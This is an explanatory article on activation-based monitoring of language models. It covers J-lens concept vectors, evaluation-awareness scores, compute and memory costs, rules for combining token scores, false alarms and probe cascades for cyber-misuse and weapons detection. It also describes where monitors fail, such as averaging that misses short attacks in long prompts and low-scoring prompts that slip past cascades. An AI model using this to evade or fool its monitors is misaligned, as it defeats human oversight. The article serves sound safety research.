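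Many current models use root-mean-square normalisation. For a vector x with d entries,

rms(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)/d)

and norm(x) divides x by rms(x), then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Let g be the list of these weights and uₜ the row of the unembedding matrix for token t. Multiplying uₜ entry by entry with g gives g⊙uₜ. The J-lens logit for token t is then

zₜ = uₜ · norm(Jh) = (g⊙uₜ) · Jh / rms(Jh)

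Moving J to the other side of the dot product gives

zₜ = vₜ·h / rms(Jh), where vₜ = Jᵀ(g⊙uₜ)

The J-lens vector for token t, vₜ, does not depend on the text, so a developer can compute it once for each word of interest. Replacing J with the identity gives the corresponding vectors for the logit lens, so every token already has a concept vector in the unembedding matrix.

Older models such as GPT-2 use a slightly different normalisation that also subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a learned bias. The subtraction is linear, so vₜ can absorb it. The bias adds a constant to each token's logit, whatever the activation. In the failed GPT-2 replication, this constant had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency, so the bias tends to raise the logits of common tokens relative to rare ones in every readout.

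A logit becomes a probability through the softmax:

log pₜ = zₜ − log Σₛ exp(zₛ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so a single log-probability still needs every token's logit. A difference between log-probabilities does not. Take a set A of words for the concept and a set B of control words, and subtract the average log-probability of B from that of A. Both averages contain the same log-sum exactly once, so it cancels:

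S(h) = mean_A(log pₜ) − mean_B(log pₜ) = w·h / rms(Jh)

Here w is the average J-lens vector for the words in A minus the average for the words in B. This is exact for the lens, however many words are in the two sets.

In a small example, activations have two entries and J maps (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁ + x₂, x₂). The learned weights g are all 1. The unembedding rows are (1, 1) for "fictional" and (0, 1) for "recipe". The J-lens vectors are then (2, 2) and (0, 1), so w = (2, 1).

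For h = (3, 1), Jh is (7, 1) and its root mean square is 5. The logits are 8/5 = 1.6 for "fictional" and 1/5 = 0.2 for "recipe", a difference of 1.4. The shortcut gives the same result, because w·h = 7 and 7/5 = 1.4. Adding thousands of other tokens to the vocabulary would lower both probabilities but leave this difference unchanged.

### The evaluation-awareness score

Gurnee and colleagues use a score of this form to look for signs that a model recognises a test. At each layer it is the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average over 100 unrelated control words, mostly common concrete nouns such as "recipe" and "guitar". They then average over the layers in which J-lens readouts are coherent, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. They define the score using log-probabilities, but the cancellation means that for K layers it equals

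S = (1/K) Σ_ℓ w_ℓ·h_ℓ / rms(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

w_ℓ = ½(v_fictional + v_simulation) − (1/100) Σ v_control

where all the vectors in the second line are those for layer ℓ. A monitor can store one w_ℓ per layer and never compute the scores of the 102 words separately.

Subtracting control words cancels the softmax sum and also removes any component c that all token vectors share. The term c·h shifts every logit equally, so it doesn't affect the probabilities, but it does change the raw score vₜ·h of a single word. Without the subtraction, that score can rise for reasons unrelated to the word.

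They cannot remove everything else that makes a word likely. For example, "fictional" may score highly when a user is discussing novels. The researchers describe the score as a proof of concept, and expect better results from using more words and having a language model filter out such cases.

### What the shortcut loses

A word's score alone doesn't determine its rank or probability. A logit of 5 may be the highest in the vocabulary at one position and the thousandth highest at another. People usually read a lens by checking whether a word is among the top 10 or 25, which requires every token's score.

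*Anthropic's J-Lens* warns that applying the softmax only to a short list of watched words causes false alarms. The probabilities on the list always add up to 100%, even when none of the words is relevant. Suppose a monitor watches three words about violence, and a user asks about the weather in London. The three words have logits of 1, 0 and 0, while "sunny" has a logit of 10. A softmax over the watched words alone gives the first one a probability of 58%, even though its probability in the full vocabulary is below 0.02%.

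The developer therefore has to set the threshold from scores on reference text. For instance, to flag 1% of harmless positions, the developer would set it at the 99th percentile of scores on harmless text. The evaluation-awareness score was centred near 1.0 on real traffic to Claude Opus 4.6, so zero is not a natural cut-off. Each set of words needs its own threshold, because J-lens vectors differ in length and some words score higher than others on ordinary text.

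The scalar rms(Jh) is the same for every token at one layer and position, so dropping it doesn't affect which word scores highest there, but it does affect comparisons between positions. Suppose the two-entry example has a second activation, (5, 7). Its dot product with w is 17, compared with 7 for the first activation. But Jh is now (17, 7), with a root mean square of 13, so the normalised score is 1.31, compared with 1.4 for the first. Dropping the scalar therefore makes the second activation look much more suspicious than the first, even though its normalised score is slightly lower.

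Computing the scalar exactly requires the whole vector Jh. A monitor can avoid this by using the raw dot product, or by dividing it by the length of h to get a cosine. Gurnee and colleagues use raw scores or cosines when they test for a single word. Neither is a rescaled version of S, because J stretches some directions more than others. A developer who uses one has to calibrate it separately rather than reuse a threshold set on log-probabilities. If a monitor averages over layers, dropping the scalars also gives more weight to layers where the dot products are larger.

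### What a word's vector measures

A J-lens vector tracks how strongly an activation disposes the model to say a word, which can differ from whether the text has the property the word names. Gurnee and colleagues compared J-lens scores with difference-of-means probes for four properties, after removing from each probe the part J-lens vectors could account for. In one test, they showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. Across the four properties, such instructions typically raised the J-lens score of the property's name by several standard deviations but left the probe within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Text that really had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations, but the property's name did not always rank high in the J-lens. For example, past-tense sentences moved the tense probe by six standard deviations while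 "past" stayed far down the ranking.

A probe trained on labelled text is thus better for detecting a property of the text itself, such as its programming language. A J-lens vector is more useful for detecting concepts in the model's reasoning, including ones not mentioned in the conversation.

### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has one vector per vocabulary token, so it can name only concepts whose names are a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and "blackmail" as "black". The reader has to infer the concept from these tokens, and a monitor for "black" would also respond to the colour. Some abstract concepts may appear weakly across many tokens even if the model represents them by a single direction. A readout also doesn't show how its words are related, so one containing "user", "threat" and "model" doesn't show who is threatening whom.

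Extending the J-lens to longer words is difficult because the probability of a later token depends on the earlier ones, which the model would first have to generate. The template lens, from the same paper, takes a different route for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The researchers run the model on these passages and average its activations at the final position. The vector for word w at a given layer is

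t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average for that word, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages. The small term λI makes the inverse stable. This is the linear discriminant vector for telling contexts in which the model is about to say w from other contexts. A monitor can use it without the unembedding matrix.

The template vector has a connection to the J-lens through Stein's lemma. If x has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and g is a differentiable function of x, then

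E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)]

Let x be the activation and g(x) the probability that the next word is w. The left side is the average effect on that probability of a small change to the activation, which is roughly what the J-lens measures for a one-token word. On the right, weighting activations by the probability of w gives

E[g(x)(x − μ)] = P(w)(μ_w − μ)

where P(w) is the overall probability of w. The right side is therefore the template vector multiplied by a constant, apart from the small term λI.

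Neither condition of the lemma holds exactly, because activations are not Gaussian and the next word also depends on activations at other positions. When those other activations are correlated with x, the template vector includes some of their influence as well as that of x. This is probably why the template lens sometimes skips to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does.

On 126 two-step questions, the J-lens recovered one-token intermediates well but did much worse on words with more tokens, and averaging the scores of a word's tokens did not help. The template lens did about equally well at every length from one to four tokens. On one-token words, it did slightly worse than the J-lens on these questions and slightly better on another set. The template lens was less reliable in the last layer, where its top ten words included the model's next word only 67% of the time. A few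 irrelevant words also ranked highly on many transcripts, so the researchers removed them from the vocabulary. Each new word needs a few hundred runs of the model, so this method is practical for a fixed watch list but takes a lot of compute for arbitrary phrases.

### The R-lens and the J++ lens

J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of a model. The J-lens researchers could not tell whether those layers lack content that the model could put into words, or whether the lens fails to read it. *R-lens* argues that errors build up as gradients pass back through many layers. It keeps the J-lens procedure but changes three rules in the backward pass, following a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation:

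- It treats the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant.
- The activation function SiLU multiplies its input z by a factor that depends on z. The R-lens treats this factor as a constant.
- Where a layer multiplies two numbers a and b, ordinary gradients credit each of them with the full product ab, a total of 2ab. The R-lens gives each half as much, so that the credits add up to ab.

These changes don't alter the model's outputs and add almost no computation. The R-lens had no advantage over the J-lens on the smallest models tested, but its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters). In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens didn't show it until layer 14. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while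 the J-lens never showed it there.

The main measure in these tests is the share of layers at which the right word is in the top ten, so a method scores higher if it finds the word early. Most concepts also appear in later layers, where the J-lens finds them too. *R-lens* concludes that its method is more useful for following a computation through the layers than for detecting whether a concept is present. A monitor that reads middle and late layers may therefore gain little from it.

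Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, address another source of noise with the J++ lens. The J-lens gives every source position equal weight, although some contribute very noisy gradients. The J++ lens groups each layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian J_c for each cluster c, and combines them with learned weights α_c:

J = Σ_c α_c J_c

In practice the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The method also applies the R-lens rules and removes spurious tokens from the list of top words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate concepts more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens, but they call the work preliminary.

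Both newer lenses still use one linear map per layer, so a developer only has to replace J in vₜ = Jᵀ(g⊙uₜ) with the new matrix and recalibrate the threshold. The token filtering doesn't affect a monitor for chosen words, which never produces a ranked list.

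## What a dot product saves over decoding the whole vocabulary

For a large model, monitoring a fixed list of 100 concepts takes less than a thousandth of the arithmetic needed to decode the whole vocabulary. In practice, though, arithmetic is a small part of the work of running a monitor. Moving activations, labelling examples and setting thresholds usually take more. A fixed list also cannot reveal concepts that are not on it.

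### Operations per token

Each entry in a dot product takes one multiplication and one addition. Scoring an activation with d entries for k concepts therefore takes about 2kd operations. The logit lens computes one dot product for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, which takes 2dV. The J-lens first multiplies the activation by a d × d matrix, for a total of 2d² + 2dV. Compared with k dot products, the J-lens takes more operations by a factor of

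(2d² + 2dV) / 2kd = (V + d) / k

Normalisation and the softmax add little to these counts.

According to its configuration file on Hugging Face, Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, activations with 8,192 entries and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. A J-lens readout at one layer takes 2.24 billion operations, the same number as 136,448 dot products. Probing for 100 concepts takes only 100 dot products, so the readout takes about 1,364 times as many operations.

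For comparison, the model itself performs roughly two operations per active parameter to process one token, ignoring the part of attention that grows with text length. SemiAnalysis lists Llama 3.3 70B, a later model with the same width and number of layers, as dense, meaning every parameter is active for every token. A forward pass therefore takes about 140 billion operations per token.

| Readout | Operations per token | Share of forward pass |
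|---|---|---|
| 100 concepts, 10 layers | 16 million | 0.01% |
| 100 concepts, 10 layers, exact J-lens normalisation | 1.4 billion | 1% |
| J-lens, 1 layer | 2.2 billion | 1.6% |
| J-lens, 25 layers | 56 billion | 40% |
| Logit lens, 80 layers | 168 billion | 120% |
| J-lens, 80 layers | 179 billion | 128% |

Decoding every layer therefore takes more arithmetic than running the model. Nearly all of that arithmetic goes into scoring every token in the vocabulary, because the J-lens matrix adds only about 6% to the operations the logit lens needs.

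Exact normalisation needs the whole vector Jh, which raises the computation for 100 concepts from less than a thousandth of a full readout to about a sixteenth. Most of the saving therefore depends on using raw scores or cosines. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores a word by its raw dot product with the activation.

### Memory

At 16 bits per number, 100 concept vectors for Llama 3 70B take 1.6 MB per layer. A J-lens matrix takes 134 MB per layer, or 10.7 GB for all 80 layers. The J-lens also needs the unembedding matrix, which is already in memory as part of the model.

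A developer could instead compute the J-lens vectors of all 128,256 tokens in advance. This would avoid the multiplication by J, but the table would take 2.1 GB per layer, or 168 GB for all 80 layers, more than the model's 140 GB of weights. Since this would save only 6% of the operations, computing the vectors in advance makes sense only for a short list of words.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains that computation limits how fast a model processes a prompt, while memory bandwidth limits how fast it generates text. To generate a token, the GPUs have to read all 140 GB of weights. A J-lens readout at every layer would add about 13 GB, because all layers can share one reading of the unembedding matrix. If the server is handling only a few requests, the readout may slow generation by far less than the 128% in the table. With many requests at once, each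 reading of the weights serves many tokens, so the operation count matters more.

### Moving activations off the GPU

Neither count includes the work of getting activations out of the serving system. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested exporting every layer's activations to the computer's main memory while models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered requests. vLLM Hook, an existing plug-in, made the model wait for each copy and prevented the use of CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that the server can replay quickly. At one request per second, the median wait for the first token was 152 to 252 milliseconds with the plug-in, compared with 12 to 34 without it.

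Yu and colleagues' tool, DMI-Lib, copies activations to a buffer on the GPU and moves them to main memory in the background, which reduced the average overhead to about 6%. This works only while the connection between the GPU and main memory can keep up with the data. When they exported 325 kinds of internal data during prompt processing, including attention patterns, the overhead rose to between 575% and 726%. A larger buffer only delayed the slowdown. Skipping some requests reduced the overhead in one test from 692% to 56%.

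A linear probe can avoid most of this traffic by running on the GPU and exporting only its scores. For 100 concepts at ten layers, the scores take 2 KB per token, while the activations at those layers take 164 KB. A full readout can also run on the GPU and export only its top words. Exporting all of its logits would take 16 times as much space as exporting the activation they come from.

Splitting a large model across several GPUs also complicates monitoring, because partway through a layer each GPU has only part of the result. When Goodfire collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model running on eight GPUs, its engineers captured the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their results, when every GPU had the complete vector. A dot product is fairly easy to compute even from a split vector. Each GPU takes the dot product of its slice of the activation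 and the matching slice of the concept vector, and the system adds up one number per GPU for each concept.

### Measured overheads

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* gives the clearest example of the gap between a probe's operation count and the delay it actually adds. Its probe is a recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters that reads one layer of Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. The probe uses about 0.69 million operations per token, or 0.0015% of what Beam uses.

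*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* reports tests with Beam running on four GPUs and serving 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared one of those GPUs, total output fell by 4.8%, though about 0.8 percentage points of that may reflect a slightly longer measurement period. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, partly because a safety rule held back each token until its score arrived. Moving the probe to a fifth GPU cut the loss in total output to 0.6%, but output per GPU was then about 20% lower than without the probe.

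Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes probes for 29 open models. The probes read several layers and add less than 0.5% to serving time. The two results are hard to compare because the models, hardware and rules for releasing tokens differ, but they suggest that a well-integrated probe adds between a fraction of a percent and a few percent of overhead, far more than its operation count implies.

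A badly integrated probe can add much more overhead. *Undercurrent* tested a deliberately slow probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took to generate a token. When generation was limited to the probe's speed, output fell by 53%. With ordinary probes the overhead was too small to measure, but the baseline varied by 5% between runs and the tests did not cover GPUs.

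Adding text to the prompt can also require more computation than the probe itself. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes run on the original prompt with one run after appending a question about whether the prompt is harmful. They put the added computation at 0.1% of the model's own without the question and 3% with it. These are rough assumptions because the model's details are confidential. The question can also delay the answer.

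### Storing activations for later

A developer who thinks of a new concept may want to score past traffic for it, but saved scores cover only the old concepts. Saving every layer's activation would allow this, but for Llama 3 70B it would take 1.3 MB per token, or 1.3 GB for a conversation of 1,000 tokens. At 14,000 tokens per second, the rate Goodfire achieved on eight GPUs with its larger model, this would come to about 1.6 petabytes a day.

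Saving a single layer's activations is more practical but still takes a lot of storage. Goodfire needed about 33 TB for one layer's activations on 3 billion tokens, even after compression. Another option is to save the text, which takes a few bytes per token, and run the model again on the conversations of interest. Rerunning the model requires a full forward pass per token, so this suits occasional searches better than repeated ones.

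### Labels, lenses and thresholds

Concept vectors from labelled examples take little compute to run, but labelling the examples can take a lot of work. A few hundred labels were enough for a probe on financial sentences. The cyber-misuse probe used about a million, covering individual requests, actions and explanations in 52,387 conversations. A language model assigned each label by working through a series of policy questions, often over several calls. Detection was still improving with the full million labels. Kramár and colleagues found that including long conversations in the training data raised the cost of training more than tenfold.

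The J-lens needs no labels, but someone has to compute its matrices. According to *U-Space* (2026), the suggested number of prompts for the reference implementation is about 100, and backward passes take most of the computation. A model with 8,192-entry activations needs 8,192 backward passes per prompt. If a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, 100 prompts of 128 tokens take as much as running the model on 100 million tokens. The developer has to repeat this for each new version of the model. Once the matrices are computed, getting the vector for another word takes one multiplication by the transposed matrix, which is far less work than processing a single token. Adding a concept therefore takes much less work with the J-lens than with labelled examples, provided that a single token names the concept.

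With either method, a threshold that works on one kind of traffic may not work on another. The cyber-misuse researchers set their thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. On new data, the same thresholds flagged 2.5% of harmless synthetic conversations, 6.9% of harmless conversations from real deployments and 0.6% of ordinary coding sessions. Calibration therefore requires harmless examples that resemble the traffic to be monitored.

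### Concepts nobody listed

The main argument for a full readout is that nobody has to guess in advance what to look for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the J-lens showed words that few developers would have put on a watch list. It showed "damn" when a model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have, and "BUT" when the researchers had written the start of an answer that went against the model's preferences.

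Even a carefully chosen list can be incomplete. The same researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections, which reduced its score on a deception test from 0.38 to 0.05. To find out why, they took the words whose J-lens scores had risen most and kept the 63 related to ethics and reflection. Removing those words' vectors from the activations raised the score only to 0.23. They suggest that the rest of the improvement may depend on words outside their list, or on changes the J-lens cannot detect.

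They also think the full readout takes little compute. They compare it with sparse dictionaries, which take a lot of compute to train and whose features need separate interpretation, and with methods that describe activations in free text, such as natural-language autoencoders. They describe the J-lens as "a single precomputed matrix multiply per layer", which leaves out the unembedding, 94% of the operations in the Llama example. But their judgement is reasonable for research and audits. Reading 25 layers, the number they use in most of their results, adds 40% to the compute of a forward pass, which hardly matters for a few thousand transcripts but would matter a great deal for all of a company's traffic.

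Reading the results is a larger problem. The top ten words at each of 25 layers come to 250 words per token, so a 1,000-token conversation would produce 250,000 words. A language model would need far more compute to read them than to read the conversation. Some of the words would also be meaningless, even outside the noisy early layers. A full readout on all traffic is therefore useful only with an automatic way to pick out the words that matter, and filtering for known words would mean going back to the fixed list.

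### Between a list and a full readout

A developer can keep some of the full readout's breadth with much less compute by reading less of the model, the text or the vocabulary.

*U-Space*, which uses the J-lens to study a model's uncertainty, reads one layer, two-thirds of the way through the model. A full readout at one layer of Llama 3 70B adds 1.6% to the compute of the forward pass. Reading one layer could miss a concept that appears only at other layers. In the planet question, for example, "Mars" and "red" appeared at different layers.

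*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) instead applies the J-lens at only 11 points in the input, reasoning and output, and adds up the probabilities of words related to testing. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens, reading all 80 layers of Llama 3 70B at 11 positions would add about 1.4% to the compute. The short word lists do not reduce this, because probabilities must be normalized over the whole vocabulary. The evaluation-awareness score avoids that step by using a difference of log-probabilities. Fixed positions work best when the developer knows where a concept is likely to appear, and they can easily miss one that appears briefly in the middle of a long answer.

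Another compromise is to use a larger word list, such as the template lens's list of about 12,700 common words. Scoring them takes 208 million operations per layer, about a tenth as many as a full J-lens readout, and the vectors take up 208 MB. The list is broad enough to turn up unexpected words, but it leaves out rare words and most technical terms.

A developer can run dot products on all traffic and full readouts on a random sample. Reading 25 layers in 1% of conversations adds 0.4% to the total computation. Sampling finds recurring patterns well but misses most individual cases. If 100 conversations in a million involve a concept missing from the developer's list of vectors, a 1% sample has a 63% chance of including at least one, but on average it misses 99. Once a reader recognises the concept in the sample, the developer can add its vector to the list and score every later conversation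 for it.

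## From token scores to an alarm

A probe produces a score for every token, but a developer must decide once per conversation whether to let it continue, block it or send it for review. That decision requires a rule for combining the scores and a threshold for the result. Harmful conversations are so rare that most alarms are false even when the probe is accurate. Developers therefore often pass flagged conversations to a slower, more accurate monitor.

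### Rules for combining scores

Let s₁, …, sₙ be the scores of a conversation's n tokens. The table applies six rules to two made-up conversations of 10,000 tokens each, and the monitor raises an alarm if a rule's result is above 0. Ordinary tokens score −2. The harmful conversation has a passage of 100 tokens in the middle that score 4 each, and the harmless one has one stray token that scores 6.

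| Rule | Formula | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σ sₜ | −1.94 | −2.00 |
| Last token | sₙ | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Maximum | max sₜ | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Maximum of rolling means | max (sₜ₋₃₉ + … + sₜ)/40 | 4.00 | −1.80 |
| Maximum of an exponential average | max eₜ, where eₜ = 0.5sₜ + 0.5eₜ₋₁ | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | Σ sₜ exp(sₜ/φ) / Σ exp(sₜ/φ), with φ = 1 | 2.82 | −0.16 |

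The mean misses the harmful passage because 9,900 ordinary tokens outweigh it. Cunningham and colleagues saw this effect in their 2025 study of requests about biological weapons. A probe that averaged over the prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, which needed 0.6% of the main model's compute. When they trained the probe the same way but scored prompts by the maximum of an exponential average, it did better than a classifier that needed 2% of the main model's compute.

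The last token's score is useful only if that token's activations contain the relevant information from earlier in the text. Using this score alone did consistently poorly in McKenzie and colleagues' tests on high-stakes conversations. Appending a question about harm makes the last token more informative, and in the 2025 study a last-token probe with such a question appended did about as well as the exponential average.

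The maximum detects the harmful passage but also reacts to the stray token. The exponential average does too, because half its weight is on the latest token and 97% is on the latest five. It has the advantage of storing only one number between tokens. The rolling mean ignores the stray token but would also miss a harmful passage of five tokens, which would score only −1.25.

The softmax-weighted mean gives more weight to higher scores. It approaches the maximum as φ goes to zero and the mean as φ grows. It classifies both examples correctly, but a million-token conversation containing the same harmful passage would score −1.77, because many tokens with tiny weights can together outweigh the passage.

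An attention probe learns a second vector q that sets the weights, separately from the vector v that measures the concept:

Σ (v·aₜ) exp(q·aₜ) / Σ exp(q·aₜ)

Here aₜ is the activation at token t. The probe can learn which tokens matter, but it can also weight the wrong ones too heavily. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the word "jammer" had a high concept score, but the probe gave the largest weights to "research" and "purposes", so it rated the request as low-stakes.

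Attention, softmax and plain averaging did best in their comparison, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its text. But plain averaging is a poor way to detect a short attack inside a long prompt, so the right rule depends on whether the concept describes a whole conversation or a passage in it.

### False alarms in long conversations

Suppose each harmless token has a 0.1% chance of scoring above the threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm if any token does. If the scores are independent, the chance of a false alarm over 2,000 tokens is

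1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

To reduce this to 1%, the developer would need a per-token false alarm rate of about 1 in 200,000. For a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the rate would have to be about 1 in 90 million.

Neighbouring tokens usually have similar scores, which makes the problem less severe. If scores came in runs of 20 identical values, 2,000 tokens would give only 100 independent chances of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one would be about 10%. The false alarm rate per conversation still grows with length, so a threshold chosen on short conversations will be too low for long ones. Averaging scores over a window before taking the maximum reduces random variation, but longer conversations still have more windows and so more chances of a false alarm.

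A monitor that can interrupt an answer has the same problem, because a single score above the threshold stops the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains a probe with this problem in mind. The probe is part of an Anthropic system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its training labels apply to whole exchanges, each a request and its answer, but in use it has to score unfinished ones.

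Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one turns harmful. If every token counts equally in training, the conflicting labels push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared beginning. The researchers therefore average the scores over 16 tokens, giving z̄ₜ, and weight the loss at each position:

L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ/τ)

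Here y is the label, σ is the sigmoid, BCE is the logistic loss and τ controls how uneven the weights are. Positions with low scores get little weight, so the probe can rate the harmless beginning as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks the probe missed, and using both reduced it further. In use, an exponential average replaces the 16-token window.

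### Thresholds and rare events

With 100 harmful conversations in a million, a monitor that flags 90% of them and 1% of the harmless ones raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its roughly 10,100 alarms are real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of conversations that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Raising d from 90% to 100% would add only ten true alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to 0.009%.

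The threshold should therefore reflect how serious each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues, who studied cyberattack requests to Gemini, choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights are 50 for the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the miss rate, and 2 for the false alarm rate on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks.

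A developer who is more worried about misses can reduce them by accepting more false alarms. In a post on the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of mostly harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. To reduce misses, Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap monitor on everything and passes what it flags to a more expensive one. If the probe costs C₁ per conversation, the second monitor costs C₂ and the probe flags a share f of all conversations, the average cost is

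C = C₁ + fC₂

Suppose the second monitor, which runs on only 1% of the traffic, confirms 95% of the true alarms in the example above and 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are real.

The cascade cannot catch harmful conversations that the probe misses. The probe misses ten of the 100, so even a perfect second monitor could not raise detection above 90%. Lowering the probe's threshold raises this limit. If the probe flagged 98% of harmful conversations and 10% of all traffic, the cascade would catch about 93 of the 100, but it would use about ten times as much compute and probably raise more false alarms. Because a false alarm from the probe alone doesn't interrupt the user, the threshold depends mainly on how much compute the developer can devote to the second monitor.

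In Cunningham and colleagues' 2025 tests, putting a probe in front of their strongest classifier cut the computation by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of performance. Some of these cascades did slightly better than the strong classifier alone, because the probe filtered out harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged. The researchers warn that these results may not hold against deliberate attacks. If attackers can find prompts that reliably score low on the probe, those prompts will never reach the stronger classifier.

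### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tested how well a probe trained on artificial text works on more realistic data. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then a message for each. In one pair, a teacher finds a chemical plant polluting the sea, and another teacher's class loses interest in composting. The training set has about 8,000 messages in four languages, with varied tones and lengths. The researchers removed ambiguous messages and those dominated by telltale words such as "minor".

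The probes were tested on six other datasets, including medical notes, doctor–patient conversations, social media posts about mental health and attempts to elicit harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these as well, so the probes may partly have learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes. Half the examples in each dataset were high-stakes, a far larger share than would be usual in deployment.

The attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B had a mean AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.929 for the same model prompted to classify the text. Another table in the paper gives 0.970 for the prompted model, so the gap may be larger. Attention probes on smaller models did nearly as well, with 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier based on word statistics did much worse than the Llama-3.3-70B probe.

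By the paper's estimates, the attention probe uses about a millionth of the compute of a separate 8-billion-parameter language model, and less than an eight-millionth of the compute of a 70-billion-parameter one.

The researchers built a cascade that sent the conversations closest to the median probe score to a language model and averaged its score with the probe's. Sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave about the same AUROC as running that model on all of them. Combining the two methods worked better than using either one alone for most language models, but with the strongest, the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, it only saved compute.

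The researchers do not recommend the median rule for real systems. It works on their test data because half the examples are high-stakes, so the median lies near the boundary between the classes. In ordinary traffic, the median conversation is clearly harmless, so the rule would send the second monitor conversations that don't need checking. A developer would instead send it the highest-scoring conversations. The probe's detection rate was much higher at false positive rates of 20% to 40% than at 1%, but at those rates the second monitor would have to process at least a fifth of the traffic.

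A few examples from the intended setting helped considerably. Adding 32 labelled conversations from the development data already improved the probe, and with more it overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. Other failures came from misleading words and contexts:

- The probe rated a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed "emergency".
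- It failed on prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering".
- Its score fell when a request for ways to harass people followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary.

The probe also did worse than almost every language model on the mental health posts, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

### Long prompts to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had only 3,175 examples, none of them long. Some test prompts combined a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless prompts of this kind averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the cyberattack request could come at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

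They also designed new ways to combine scores. MultiMax passes each activation through a small neural network, scores the result with several vectors and adds up each vector's highest score. A rolling attention probe computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. Both use a neural network, so neither is strictly a linear probe. They got another design from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its results. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at variants of MultiMax without being given the idea.

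The table shows error rates on long prompts. The last column is the average over all nine test sets, weighted so that false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as misses.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, exponential average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
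| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| MultiMax with 20 vectors | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.2% |

Averaging the token scores almost never detected an attack among hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens. The attention probe had the same problem, even though its weights depend on the text. Rules based on a simple maximum detected nearly all the attacks but raised many false alarms, at least partly because the researchers had set the thresholds on short prompts. The rolling attention probe avoided both problems without resource-intensive training on long prompts.

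The new designs may matter less when a probe is used on data that resemble its training data. On twelve public datasets with no shift between training and test data, the ordinary attention probe performed about as well as AlphaEvolve's design. Both had an AUROC about 0.03 higher than logistic regression.

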